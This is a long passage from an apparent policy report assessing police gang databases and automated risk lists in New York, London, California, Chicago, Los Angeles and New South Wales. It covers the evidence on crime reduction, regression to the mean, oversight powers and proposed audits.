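New York's rule requires police to take a person off the list unless one of the rule's grounds for keeping them applies. But in practice an entry stays visible until somebody reviews it, so a staff shortage or a software fault keeps people on the list. OIG-NYPD recommended hiding any entry from searches once its review was 60 days overdue, but the department rejected the idea.

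A safer system would hide each entry on its due date unless an officer had already justified keeping it. The officer would have to cite new, dated evidence of current gang involvement, and a second person would check it before approving the renewal. The software would calculate the next deadline itself, so that nobody could enter a wrong date, such as one in the year 3003.

Under this default, a busy unit could lose sight of active members for a while. Police can limit this risk by starting reviews early, taking the people linked to recent shootings first, and restoring an entry when they find the evidence. If all 3,846 of New York's forgotten entries had lapsed on time, the department would have had to restore 368 of them under its own rules, and the other 3,478 people would have lost a label that it later agreed to remove.

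## Asking whether the list reduces crime

Even a well-run gang database will include some people who don't belong in it, and some of them will be searched, jailed or deported as a result. To justify that harm, police need to show that fewer people are shot, stabbed or robbed than would have been without the list. The benefit has to come from the list itself, because police would still have arrest records, case files and field notes without it.

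Stories of solved cases cannot show whether the list reduces crime. Suppose a detective searches for a robber's nickname, finds it in the database and makes an arrest. The search helped, but the detective might have got the same name from an old arrest report or a colleague in the gang unit. Police departments also have little reason to publicize cases where a gang label led detectives to the wrong man. An assessor can get a fairer picture by taking a random sample of searches and counting how many turned up something no other police record contained, how many turned up nothing and how many misled the investigation.

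Even that count would miss the benefit police value most, which is preventing shootings, because a prevented shooting leaves no case file. A lack of documented successes is therefore weak evidence that a list is useless.

### The case for New York's database

Police defend these lists by pointing out that a few people are involved in much of the violence. Braga cites a study of more than 20 cities in which, on average, less than 1% of residents belonged to gangs, drug crews and similar groups, but those groups were connected to more than half of the shootings and homicides. If police know who these people are, they can concentrate on them instead of stopping thousands of others.

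New York's claim that its database prevents retaliation also depends on speed. Suppose someone shoots a crew member at 9 p.m. With the database, officers may identify the victim's crew and its rivals in minutes and be outside the building where the rivals meet by 11 p.m. Arrest records and case files may hold the same information, but a detective who has to piece it together could finish after the victim's crew has retaliated. If the database prevented even a few killings a year, that would be a strong reason to keep some form of it.

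This is a plausible account of how a list could save lives. However, the research that supporters cite most often tests something else.

### New York's gang takedowns

In *Can Precision Policing Reduce Gun Violence?* (2021), Chalfin, LaForest and Kaplan studied "gang takedowns", coordinated raids in which New York police arrest many suspected gang members. They found that shootings in and around public housing developments fell by about a third in the first year after a takedown.

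Shooting and homicide rates were already falling across the city, dropping by around 50% between 2011 and 2018, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Precision Policing to Reduce Gun Violence*. But the takedowns took place at different times between 2011 and 2019, so developments that police had not yet raided provide a comparison. That makes the study much stronger evidence than a citywide trend. The main remaining doubt is whether police raided developments at the height of a feud, when shootings might soon have fallen anyway.

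The study measures the effect of raids, not of the database. Chalfin, writing for the Niskanen Center, described heavily armed officers raiding two Manhattan housing complexes and waking residents with shouts and banging on doors. Violence may have fallen afterward because the most active shooters were in jail or because those still free feared arrest. Detectives may have used the database to choose whom to investigate, but measuring how much it helped would require comparing takedowns planned with and without it. The study period also began two years before the current database, although police had other gang records then.

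Even if detectives needed a list to plan the raids, it had to include only people linked to the crews under investigation. The result does not show that police need to list thousands of other people.

### Why listed people tend to improve anyway

Police often list people when they are in the most trouble, and such people tend to do better afterward even if nobody intervenes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The number of times someone is arrested in a year depends partly on lasting habits and partly on chance, such as a fight that got out of hand. People chosen because they had a bad year will usually have better luck the next year, so they tend to be arrested less.

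In a hypothetical town of 1,000 young men, 100 have a 60% chance of being arrested for violence each year, and the other 900 have a 10% chance. Police list everyone arrested in the first year and then do nothing.

| | Arrested in year 1 | Arrested in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 listed men | 150 | 45 |
| 850 other men | 0 | 105 |
| Whole town | 150 | 150 |

An evaluator who looked only at the listed men would report a 70% fall in arrests, although violence in the town had not changed. The list did identify riskier men, since 30% of those listed were arrested in the second year, compared with 12% of the others. A list can therefore identify higher-risk people without reducing crime.

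### The New South Wales evaluation

Regression to the mean was the central problem in an evaluation of the Suspect Targeting Management Plan, which police in the Australian state of New South Wales introduced in the early 2000s. Officers nominated people they thought likely to offend, and local police chose the targets at a meeting. Police were supposed to tell targets they had been selected, then searched them regularly, visited their homes and checked whether they were obeying bail conditions. Targets did not have to be gang members, but the risk assessment included known criminal associations.

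Yeong (2020), in *An evaluation of the Suspect Target Management Plan*, analyzed court records for the state's crime statistics bureau, BOCSAR. The main analysis compared the 12 months before and after listing for 10,106 people whom police had listed between 2005 and 2018. Closer surveillance can itself lead police to detect more crime, so Yeong counted only proven offenses that victims usually report, such as robbery, serious assault, burglary and theft. The revised edition, BOCSAR (2020), gives these results:

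| Outcome within 12 months | Share before listing | Change after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the selected offenses | 41.8% | Down 6.1 points |
| Any of the selected offenses, under-18s | 65.4% | Down 14.2 points |
| Any of the selected offenses, Aboriginal people | 46.8% | Down 4.3 points |
| A selected violent offense | 5.0% | No significant change |
| A prison sentence | 18.9% | Up 9.2 points |

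In the original edition, Yeong concluded that the plan was "effective in reducing crime". According to 2GB's *The proactive police program behind a drop in family violence*, the state's acting police commissioner publicized an even larger result, a 43% fall in offending among people on a separate version of the plan for domestic violence. But Yeong had warned that these offenders knew they were being watched and might have pressured victims not to report them.

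Three critics objected that people's offending had risen steeply just before police listed them, so it would probably have fallen anyway. One of them, Popovic, simulated a plan that had no effect, and Yeong's method still showed a fall in crime. In its *Response to comments on ‘An evaluation of the Suspect Target Management Plan’* (2021), BOCSAR accepted that regression to the mean had probably inflated the results. It changed its wording from "effective in reducing crime" to "associated with a reduction in crime".

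The bureau also repeated the analysis without the months immediately before and after listing. The fall shrank from 6.1 points to between 2.3 and 2.9. For under-18s it shrank from 14.2 points to between 4.0 and 6.1, and for Aboriginal people it was no longer statistically significant.

Even the smaller figures may not reflect a real effect. The bureau acknowledged that its new checks also found a fall in Popovic's simulation, in which the plan had no effect. It replied that the simulation was unrealistic, because about 95% of the simulated people had offended in the year before listing, compared with about 40% of the real ones. That is a fair objection to estimating the size of the error from the simulation, but it does not show that the remaining fall is real. Another critic, Watson, concluded that the study was too weak to reasonably assess the plan's results.

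Yeong attributed about 85% of the fall to deterrence rather than imprisonment, because most of it occurred among people who spent less than a month in custody during the following year. But people who stop offending, for whatever reason, are less likely to be locked up, so sorting people by their later time in custody puts many of them in the low-custody groups.

If the reduction was real, police searches and visits could have produced it without a central list. Other programs also add services. An initiative in Glasgow offered gang members job training, education and housing if they promised in writing to give up violence and weapons. An evaluation found that violence and knife carrying fell more among participants than among similar young men from another part of the city. That comparison is better than Yeong's, but it tests the whole program, not the police intelligence used to choose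 participants.

Services don't guarantee a reduction in crime either. *An outcome evaluation of the NSW Youth Action Meetings pilot program* (Boiteux, 2026) found that the New South Wales program, which brought several agencies together to help young people, had no significant association with proven offenses or with how often participants became victims of crime.

### How the plan treated young people

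While BOCSAR was evaluating the plan's effect on crime, the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, the state's police oversight body, was investigating its use on children. The commission's *Operation Tepito Interim Report* (2020) covered 429 people under 18 whom police had nominated for the plan between August 2016 and August 2018. Police had charged them an average of 26 times each before listing them, but had never charged four of them, including a nine-year-old. Using alerts in police records, the commission counted 72% of the group as possibly Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Police thought those alerts overstated the figure and put it at 47%.

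The commission found no significant evaluation of the plan in its first two decades. Police told the commission that they could consider their strategies effective if they had not detected further offenses. That test would credit the plan with every improvement that would have happened anyway. Records of one meeting suggest that police contact could also count as a reason to keep someone on the list. A 15-year-old stayed on the active list because there had been "1 case action in the past 2 weeks", and the only action recorded was a bail check that the teenager had complied with.

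Police then revised the plan, but the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission's *Operation Tepito Final Report* (2023) found that little had changed for the 133 young people it examined. Records suggested that officers sometimes searched young people because they were on the list, without legal grounds. Some families felt harassed by the repeated police visits. The commission also found that police reviews still did not adequately assess whether the plan reduced offending. Police stopped using the plan on under-18s in October 2023 and said they would end it for adults that December.

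For the main version of the plan, BOCSAR's study had found a larger fall among under-18s, the group for which the commission documented these harms, than among adults. But 65% of these under-18s had committed one of the selected offenses in the year before listing, so much of the apparent benefit could have been regression to the mean. Their risk of a prison sentence also rose by 6.8 percentage points, from 13.1%. Some of those sentences may have been for offenses committed before listing, so the plan may not have caused the whole increase.

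### What happened when London removed names

London offers some evidence about the effect of taking people off a list. The mayor's policing office, MOPAC, published its main review, *Review of the MPS Gangs Violence Matrix*, in December 2018 and later followed up on the changes. The Mayor of London reported that the matrix shrank from 3,881 people in August 2017 to 1,933 in the 2022 review.

According to the Mayor of London, most of the people removed from the list had very low rates of offending and victimization in the year before and the year after removal. The Mayor also reported that in an earlier analysis of removed people in the green band, the lowest harm rating, most had no charges in the six months before or after removal.

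These results support removing low-risk people. They are slightly more reassuring because a group chosen after an unusually quiet period would be expected to do somewhat worse afterward (regression to the mean). But a result about "most" people can hide a dangerous minority. If 10 of 100 people committed a stabbing after removal, the other 90 could still have no charges. To estimate the effect of removal, analysts would need to compare these people with similar people whom police kept on the matrix.

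The results also provide little evidence about whether the matrix reduced violence by the people with the highest scores. Those people might also have received extra police attention or help to leave a gang, so even if they offended less, it would be unclear how much the list contributed. The mayor's figure that gangs were linked to 81% of London's shootings is a measure of how serious the problem was, and is not evidence that the matrix helped to solve it.

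MOPAC (2021) warned that police measures of gang crime are probably inaccurate and may miss some of it, so an evaluator would also have to use them carefully. If police classify a crime as gang-related when the suspect is on a list, removing half the names will reduce recorded gang crime even if nobody behaves differently. Total shootings and stabbings are a safer measure.

### Los Angeles after CalGang

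Los Angeles's withdrawal from CalGang in 2020 might look like a natural experiment. In February, the city's police chief still called the database "a critical tool" for solving violent crime (LAPD, 2020). On June 19, after investigators had found falsified entries, the department stopped using it (LAPD, *Los Angeles Police Department Places Moratorium on Use of CalGang System*, 2020). The chief made the withdrawal permanent by mid-July.

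But the department left CalGang during the pandemic, weeks after the murder of George Floyd set off nationwide protests. Murders rose sharply across the United States that year, including in New York, which kept its gang database. A rise in Los Angeles would therefore not show that CalGang had reduced violence, and a fall when murders later declined nationwide would not show that it had been useless. For the same reason, New York's low number of shootings in 2025, after police had removed almost half the names on its list, does not prove that the removed names were unnecessary.

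Researchers could compare Los Angeles with nearby cities whose police kept using CalGang. The comparison would measure the loss of a shared index rather than of all gang intelligence, because Los Angeles officers still had arrest reports and other local records. The other cities also lost part of the database, because the California Department of Justice barred them from using Los Angeles's records.

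### Tests that police could run

A department could learn more by changing access to the list in stages. It could group neighboring precincts and randomly choose the order in which each group's officers stop seeing gang labels in searches. Grouping neighbors would reduce the problem of crews that cross precinct boundaries. Officers would still see arrest records, case files and warnings about specific threats. Researchers would compare shootings in precincts with and without the labels during the same months, so that a citywide rise or fall would affect both. A department introducing a new list could give officers access in stages, also in random order.

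Such a trial could detect a large effect but might miss a modest one. If half of New York went without the labels for six months, each half would expect about 172 shootings at the 2025 rate of 688 a year. Even if the labels made no difference, the halves would differ by about 18 or more shootings roughly a third of the time by chance. A database that cut shootings by a third would stand out, but a 10% reduction, or about 17 shootings, would not. Detecting the smaller effect would take several years or a trial across several cities.

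Police may refuse to withhold information that they believe saves lives. They could instead have two teams of analysts work separately after each shooting. One team would use arrest records, case files and field notes, and the other would use the same records plus the gang database. Within a few hours, each team would name the people most likely to retaliate or be attacked, and officers would act on both sets of names without knowing which team had named whom.

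After a year, researchers would count how many later shooters and victims each team had named, how quickly it had named them, and how many of the other people it named became neither. If the team with the database was no faster or more accurate, the claim that the database prevents retaliation would be much weaker. If that team regularly named people in danger whom the other team missed, police would have evidence that the list adds useful information, and could see which entries had helped.

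## Deciding whether to repair, replace or close a list

When a review finds serious faults in a police list, the authorities can repair it by changing its rules and correcting its entries, replace it with a new system, or close it. London, California, Chicago and New York faced this choice after official reviews criticized their lists. The outcomes depended as much on who could make the police act as on the remedy chosen.

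### London: a legal order, then closure

The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator that later fined Newham council over the leaked list, investigated London's Gangs Violence Matrix in 2018. In *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, it accepted that police had a valid reason to keep such a list but found that they were using it unlawfully. They did not properly distinguish victims of crime from offenders, and they shared the list more widely than necessary. A council housing officer given the names of a stabbed boy and his suspected attacker, but not told which was which, might have treated both as dangerous.

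In November 2018 the regulator issued an enforcement notice to the Metropolitan Police. It required the force to explain more clearly who counted as a gang member and to mark which people were victims and which were actual or suspected offenders, according to the BBC's *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. The force also had to erase informal lists of people who no longer met the criteria. Otherwise, someone removed from the matrix could stay on another police list.

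By early 2020 the regulator was satisfied that the force had complied. Since the previous autumn, police had removed 374 people from the matrix and added 181, leaving 2,552. This cut the list by 193 people, or about 7%, though it had already shrunk considerably since 2017.

The Metropolitan Police maintained that the matrix saved lives. It cited 7,000 people whose recorded offenses rose before police listed them, fell sharply while they were on the matrix, and fell more slowly after they came off, but regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern.

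The force discontinued the matrix even though it had complied with the notice. It promised a complete redesign in October 2022, but then decided to end the list on February 13, 2024. It kept the data for another year, solely to answer people who asked what it held about them, and planned to destroy everything on February 13, 2025. People could obtain their records during that year, but only if they knew to ask. If police destroyed the data as planned, someone who now suspects he lost a job because of the matrix can no longer get his entry to prove it.

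London's police force replaced its gang list with the Violence Harm Assessment, a tool for identifying the people the force considers most violent. The force still ranks individuals, so the new tool needs the same checks as the old list.

### California: a new overseer and public rules

California repaired its database by taking control of it away from the police bodies that had run it. The state auditor's 2016 review of CalGang made 30 recommendations, and the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendations* (2016) records what became of them:

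| Addressed to | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State legislature | 9 | Lawmakers enacted all 9 |
| California Department of Justice | 13 | 10 fully implemented, 2 partly, 1 marked "resolved" |
| Los Angeles, Santa Ana and Santa Clara agencies | 6 | 5 fully implemented, 1 marked "resolved" |
| Sonoma County Sheriff's Office | 2 | Refused both |

Lawmakers put the state justice department in charge of CalGang. It had to set the entry criteria through public regulations, with hearings, and define which offenses were consistent with gang activity, which the old governing committee had never done. The department also had to arrange regular audits and publish annual figures on how many people police added and removed.

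State law now also deals with some of the misuse the auditor found. Police may not disclose records from a shared gang database for employment or military screening, according to *Criminal Organizations* (2023) in the South San Francisco Police Department's policy manual. They also may not disclose the records for immigration enforcement unless a state or federal statute or regulation requires it.

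The justice department made less progress on old entries. The two recommendations it only partly implemented called for police to recheck every gang in CalGang by June 2018 and every person by September 2019. Sonoma, where the auditor had found the most unsupported entries, refused to review its records, and the auditor could publish the refusal but not overrule it.

CalGang has shrunk by about 93% in ten years, from more than 150,000 people in November 2015 to 9,948 records in September 2025. Probable causes include automatic deletion after five years without an update, fewer new entries and the Los Angeles police's withdrawal in 2020. The published totals don't separate these causes, so they don't show how many people police removed because the evidence was weak.

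State audits offer better evidence of improvement. In 2016, the state auditor found too little support for listing 13 of the 100 people it reviewed. In the year to September 2024, the justice department failed 2% of the records it audited. The two reviews used different samples and may have applied different standards, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the remaining entries are better documented.

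### Chicago: a replacement that never came

Chicago's inspector general made 27 recommendations to the police in April 2019. The department agreed to carry out most of them in full and others in part, and refused one. Its main promise was a new database, the Criminal Enterprise Information System, to replace gang records it held in at least 18 forms and systems.

Two years later the department had made "minimal progress", according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD's "Gang Database"* (2021). It had no clear timetable, nobody was clearly in charge, and officers were still using the old data. The department also had not explained how the new system would help fight crime. Police employees had told the inspector general that gang labels often became inaccurate as soon as officers recorded them, a problem that new software would not have solved.

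The department also loosened the planned rules without telling the public. A draft from February 2020 allowed district officers to add someone only while completing an arrest report. In July the department dropped that limit in an internal draft but left the stricter version on its website for eight months.

In November 2020 Chicago settled a lawsuit over the old records. Police agreed to stop using gang arrest cards to add people, to block access to the old card data and to publish figures on entries and appeals, according to WTTW News' *Scrap Plans for New Chicago Gang Database, Interim Police Oversight Board Urges*. But in November 2022 a sergeant told the city's new civilian oversight commission that officers had stopped adding people through the cards only "two to three months ago", almost two years after the settlement.

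By then the old system listed 35,091 people and the new one 1,074, about 3% as many, because officials were trying to verify old entries before transferring them. These totals do not show how many of the other entries had failed verification and how many were still waiting for it.

The department had classified the rules for the new system so that it could adopt them without approval from the Community Commission for Public Safety and Accountability. On September 7, 2023, the commission voted 5–0 to end that practice, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2023). Every police policy on gang data must now be a "general order", which requires the commission's approval. The police put the change into effect on November 6, according to the commission's *Department Directives System* (2023).

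WTTW News' *Police Oversight Board Votes to Permanently Scrap New Chicago Gang Database* (2023) described the vote as the end of the replacement plan. That was true politically, but the commission did not legally ban gang databases, so the police can propose another one and a future commission could approve it.

### New York: repair under threat of abolition

New York's police kept their database and changed the rules. OIG-NYPD made 17 recommendations in 2023, and the police accepted 11, rejected five and said they would consider one. By October 2025, according to the New York City Department of Investigation, the police had fully carried out six of the accepted recommendations, partly carried out four and not carried out one.

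Police had rewritten the entry and renewal rules, but they still had not named the agencies that may receive the information, required a supervisor to review renewals, notified any parents, or removed details of sealed arrests from the forms. The proposals they had rejected included hiding overdue entries and letting some children appeal, which would both have reduced police control over who stayed on the list.

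In February 2025 Michael Gerber, a deputy police commissioner, told the city council that the NYPD had implemented most of the recommendations, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Changes and reductions in the NYPD's gang database* (2025). Eight months later the inspectors counted six of the 17 recommendations as complete, so his claim is true only if unfinished changes count as implemented.

He was right that the list had shrunk. It fell from 16,141 people in December 2022 to 13,989 in June 2024 and 8,563 in October 2025, a 47% drop. City investigators announced a 39% drop, measured from June 2024. Much of the drop since June 2024 came from clearing overdue reviews. The investigators made 13 more recommendations, including regular internal audits and training for officers who nominate people.

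A bill before the city council, Int. 460, would abolish the database and prohibit a successor. According to Intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 460* (2026), 26 of the council's 51 members had sponsored it, just enough to pass it if they all vote in favor. The bill was introduced on January 29, 2026, but was still in committee in early December. If the mayor vetoed it, the council would need 34 votes to override him.

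Mayor Zohran Mamdani has become less committed to abolishing the NYPD's gang database. Amsterdam News reported that in September 2025, while running for mayor, he backed legislation to end the database, which he said listed young people for things like staying out late or posting photographs. By April 2026 he was discussing the results of the reforms instead. After a shooting in Brooklyn killed a seven-month-old girl that month, Commissioner Jessica Tisch said police would use the database to help prevent retaliation, Stratman reported in *Mayor Mamdani steps back from pledge on total elimination of NYPD gang database*.

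On November 16 Mamdani announced that he would keep another campaign promise by disbanding the Strategic Response Group, a police unit known for its aggressive handling of protests. Tisch, who had defended the unit's tactics, welcomed the plan. *Mamdani unveils plan to disband controversial NYPD unit* (Sanders, 2026) reports no decision on the gang database.

### The case for repair

Repair has already helped thousands of people in New York, where the gang database holds about 7,600 fewer names than in 2022. The city council has debated abolishing the database since at least 2025 but has not passed a bill. Someone who wants fewer people labeled as gang members might therefore prefer steady pressure on the police to a ban that may never pass.

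Abolitionists can reply that a shorter list may be no more accurate. Suppose 6,000 of the 16,000 names on a list are wrong, and police remove half the names at random. The new list has 8,000 names, 3,000 of them wrong, so its positive predictive value is still 62.5%. The change would matter a great deal to the 3,000 people who lost a wrong label, but it would not make the list more accurate. New York's removals were not random, but nobody has measured whether they left a list with a larger share of real gang members.

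Police also argue that people would die if the database were closed. Tisch told the council in May 2025 that all 27 alleged members of Tren de Aragua indicted in a recent case were in the database, according to citymeetings.nyc. This shows that prosecutors charge some people on the list, but not that the list led detectives to any of them, since officers may have added them during the long investigation. Nor does it show how many people on the list prosecutors will never charge.

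### The case for abolition

Campaigners for abolition argue that better paperwork cannot fix a list made up almost entirely of Black and Hispanic people. Michelle Dahl, who heads the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, said "There is no fixing NYPD's gang database" in the group's *S.T.O.P. Expresses Concern Mamdani Backtracks on Gang Database Ban* (2026). The list's racial make-up hardly changed as it shrank under the reforms, which supports her view in one respect. Defenders such as Braga reply that the make-up partly reflects who is involved in shootings and that abolition could widen the disparity.

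A second argument is that police cannot control how a list will be used. Officers may collect names to prevent retaliation, but the same entries can end up with immigration authorities, as The Intercept found. Legislators can restrict such sharing, as California has, but they can also repeal the restriction. California's restriction already has an exception for disclosures that other laws require. Deleting the data is safer if no other agency has a copy.

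Abolitionists also say that police have had years to prove these lists work and have failed. At a 2024 council hearing, New York officials could not say how many shootings their database had prevented, Amsterdam News reported. Anthony Driver, president of Chicago's oversight commission, said there was no evidence that the city's database had made anyone safer. He told the commission that his own father had been on it despite never being involved with gangs.

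The shootings a database prevents are hard to count, but the lack of a figure is a poor reason to keep labeling people. Former Chicago police superintendent Garry McCarthy has said that losing the database probably made gang crime harder to track, according to the Illinois Policy Institute's *4,098 Chicagoans killed in gang crime in 20 years*. He may be right, but harder tracking does not show that violence rose, since police may only be classifying fewer crimes as gang-related.

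### Where labels go after closure

If a department closes its central list, officers may keep gang labels in precinct spreadsheets or personal notes that nobody audits. Listed people could then lose even the limited protections they had. This is a serious argument for repair, and Chicago's experience partly supports it.

In 2024 Chicago's police drafted rules for breaking up groups of suspected gang members on the street. The draft let officers rely on an unspecified "Department record" of a person's gang membership. A coalition of civil-rights groups warned that this wording could let officers consult the old databases (ACLU of Illinois, *Coalition Comments on CPD's Draft Policies Regarding Gang and Narcotics-Related Loitering Enforcement*, 2024). The coalition also objected that police had issued the draft as special orders, which appeared to bypass the commission's approval again.

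Chicago's labels may also survive outside the city. The Illinois State Police keep a gang file that ICE can search. Chicago police did not answer when reporters asked whether the department still sent names to the state system or whether its old entries remained there, according to WTTW News' *Illinois State Police Keeps Data on Suspected Gang Members. ICE Has Access*.

Keeping an official list does not prevent informal ones. In London, the regulator ordered police to erase informal lists while the Gangs Matrix was still in use, and police in Portland, Oregon, kept an undisclosed gang list alongside their official one. A rule that covers gang labels wherever police store them is better protection. The South San Francisco manual generally forbids officers to keep files on individuals outside the approved intelligence system. Chicago's order covers all policies on gang data. How New York's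 bill would affect precinct files depends on how it defines a successor database.

Before a list closes, an outside auditor should make an inventory of every system that contains its labels. The auditor should keep the power to search those systems after closure, when officers are most likely to need a substitute for the official list.

### Which powers made police act

Police did much less when they could ignore an overseer without consequences:

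| Place | What the overseer could do | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| London | Issue an order that police had to obey | Compliance in about 15 months |
| California | Recommend changes, which lawmakers then enacted | State audits and annual figures, but incomplete checks of old entries |
| Chicago, 2019–2021 | Recommend changes | "Minimal progress" on the replacement |
| Chicago, since November 2023 | Withhold approval from any gang-data policy | No new database, but a dispute over the loitering rules |
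| New York | Recommend changes and inspect the files again | Six of 17 recommendations complete, and a list almost half as long |

New York is a partial exception, since its inspectors could not give the police orders. But they returned, read individual files and published their findings, including the department's complete failure to notify parents. The department also faced an abolition bill and, from April 2025, a class action. Four places are too few to separate the effects of these pressures, but Chicago's police also faced a critical audit and a lawsuit and still missed their commitments.

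Published figures help outsiders notice when a promised change has not happened. California's annual reports show how many people police add and remove, and how many records fail an audit. Chicago's commission had no such figures, and learned from a sergeant's remark at a meeting that officers were still using the forbidden arrest cards.

A deadline for rechecking entries should carry a consequence if police miss it. California's auditor set dates for rechecking every CalGang entry, but police could miss them and keep the entries. A law could instead require police to check each entry against its source documents within 12 months and remove any entry not confirmed by then. An outside auditor would test a random sample. At two hours per entry, checking New York's 8,563 entries would take about nine people a full year. A department that believes its list prevents killings should be willing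 to assign that many staff. If it will not do the work, or if the check confirms few entries, the council has good grounds to close the list.

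## Applying the tests to automated risk lists

A police force that gives up its gang list may replace it with an automated risk list. London's police, for example, now rank people by a harm score. A formula turns police records into a score for each person, and the force lists those who score highest, so no officer has to nominate anyone. Officials still determine who is listed by choosing the data, the formula and the threshold in advance.

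### How software makes a list

The designers of a risk list first decide whose records to score, such as everyone police have arrested in the past four years. They then choose an outcome to predict, such as being shot within 18 months, and the inputs, which are recorded facts that may help to predict it. Each input gets a weight, which officials can set by judgment, as they did for Boston's gang points and the federal form for Tren de Aragua. They can also train a model, which means that software finds the weights that best fit past cases with known outcomes. The weighted inputs produce a score, and the force lists either everyone above a cut-off or a fixed number of people with the highest scores.

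A single record can decide whether someone is listed. Suppose a model estimates a man's chance of being involved in a shooting next year from his arrests for violence in the past two years (a) and the number of times he has been shot (s):

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 0.8a − 1.2s))

A man with no such arrests or injuries has a risk of 0.7%. The risk rises to 10% for a man with two arrests and one gunshot wound, which is enough to put him on the list if the cut-off is 8%. But if one of those arrests belongs to another man with the same name, his risk should be 5% and he should not be listed.

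The outcome a risk model is trained to predict matters as much as its inputs. If it is trained to predict arrests for shootings, its scores will partly reflect whom police tend to arrest. If the outcome is being "involved" in a shooting, likely victims and likely attackers both get high scores, and an officer who sees only the score cannot tell them apart.

### What the earlier tests become

For an automated list, the entry criteria are the inputs, the weights and the cut-off. An assessor can work out the weakest combination of facts that reaches the cut-off, as with a paper points system. Training a model can reduce double counting because the software gives less weight to a second input that adds little information, whereas a hand-made formula counts both in full. The assessor should also check whether any inputs are themselves earlier judgments. If a gang label adds to the score, every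 unsupported entry in the gang database can affect the new list.

To check the evidence, the assessor traces each data point to its source, as in an audit of a gang list. The assessor also confirms that each report concerns the right person and finds out how the case ended. An arrest that ended in acquittal should not count as proof of violence.

The assessor should check accuracy separately. One person's outcome cannot show whether a 10% risk score was right, so the assessor has to examine groups. For example, a force could train a model on records up to the end of 2024, score people on January 1, 2025, and compare the scores with what happened that year. If the scores are accurate, about 10% of the people given a risk of about 10% will have been involved in a shooting. The list's positive predictive value is the share of listed people who had the predicted outcome. It can be low even for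 a good model, because shootings are rare. The assessor should repeat the comparison for each racial group, using an outcome that depends as little as possible on police choices.

Expiry dates apply to both the data and the model. Old arrests should lose weight and eventually drop out, and the force should recalculate scores often enough to include recent events. It should also retest the model and retrain it when crime patterns change, because weights that fitted shootings in 2018 may fit shootings in 2026 poorly.

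For an automated risk list, notice must include an explanation that the person can contest. A useful letter lists the dated records behind his score and identifies those without which he would fall below the cut-off, rather than telling him only that he scored 10%. The man in the example could then show that he was not the person police arrested.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago police used a series of risk models from 2012 to 2019, with $3.8 million in federal grants, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models. The first version predicted who would become a homicide victim. For each person, it counted the homicide victims who had previously been arrested with that person, and those who had previously been arrested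 with someone else arrested with that person.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated that version for RAND, a research organization. In March 2013, police gave district commanders a list of 426 people. The police had adjusted the computer's ranking, so these were not simply the 426 highest scorers. Chicago had 405 homicides over the following year, and three of the victims were on the list.

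Those three deaths amount to 0.7% of the 426 people listed, a rate 233 times that of Chicagoans without a criminal record. But the other 423 people on the list were not killed, and more than 99% of the year's victims were not on it. The rate was also about twice that of 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one of the same arrest links to a homicide victim, so the ranking added little to knowing that someone had such a link.

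Some people with high scores had not made the list, so the researchers could compare similar listed and unlisted people. They found no significant difference in the chance of being killed or shot. But listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this estimate is based on only nine arrests in the listed group. The model was built to find potential victims, but the police said that officers had consulted the list for suspects after shootings.

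The study tested both a prediction and a poorly organized program. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and more than two-thirds of the district presentations that Saunders and colleagues observed did not mention the list. Most districts told officers only to contact the people on it. A better model combined with real help might still have a benefit. The designers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a large improvement, but neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions two to five.

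Later versions scored far more people, reaching 399,412 by July 2018, because the police scored everyone they had arrested in the four years before the calculation. An arrest for a minor driving offense was enough for a score, but people who had been shot could not have one if they had never been arrested. The model counted arrests as proof of guilt even when prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. Its data included crimes recorded after the supposed offender's death.

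Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. A man who stayed out of trouble throughout kept his old score, and a man first arrested in 2017 had none. All police personnel could see the scores on a dashboard, and officers began mentioning them in arrest reports in March 2015. The county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors had all received scores, although senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access.

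Police also misunderstood what the scores meant. One district commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were members. In the department's own data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. A score could contribute to a warning visit, after which the person might face harsher charges if police arrested him again.

The department shut down the program in November 2019. In August, with the grant about to expire, it still had not received the model itself from the university team, so it could not have continued the program alone.

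### Los Angeles's LASER points

Los Angeles used a simpler formula in Operation LASER, which began in 2011. The program increased patrols in places with gun crime and listed people it called Chronic Offenders. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) sets out the points:

| Fact about the person | Original points | Change in 2017 |
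|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | — |
| On parole or probation | 5 | — |
| Prior arrest with a handgun | 5 | 5 for each gun incident in the past two years |
| Violent crime on the person's record | 5 | 5 for each violent-crime arrest in the past two years |
| "Quality police contact" in the past two years | 1 each | — |

Each police area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points. Under the 2017 rules, one arrest for an armed robbery could add ten points, five for the violence and five for the gun. A gang label added five more, but the program's written instructions included no criteria for deciding who was a gang member. Contacts with police also added points, so extra stops of listed people could generate more evidence against them. Staff told the inspector general that only contacts connected with a gun incident counted, but that rule was not in the instructions.

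Officers often ignored the formula. The inspector general visited eight areas and found that five took names from officers' informal referrals. Three of those five calculated the points afterward to enter the names in the database, which made the referrals appear to be based on the formula. Two of the eight areas did not use points, and three listed people who had been arrested only for property crimes.

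In August 2018 the database listed 637 people, of whom 112 (18%) had zero points. Of the 255 people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime. Besides missing paperwork, the list had people on it who did not fit the program's stated purpose.

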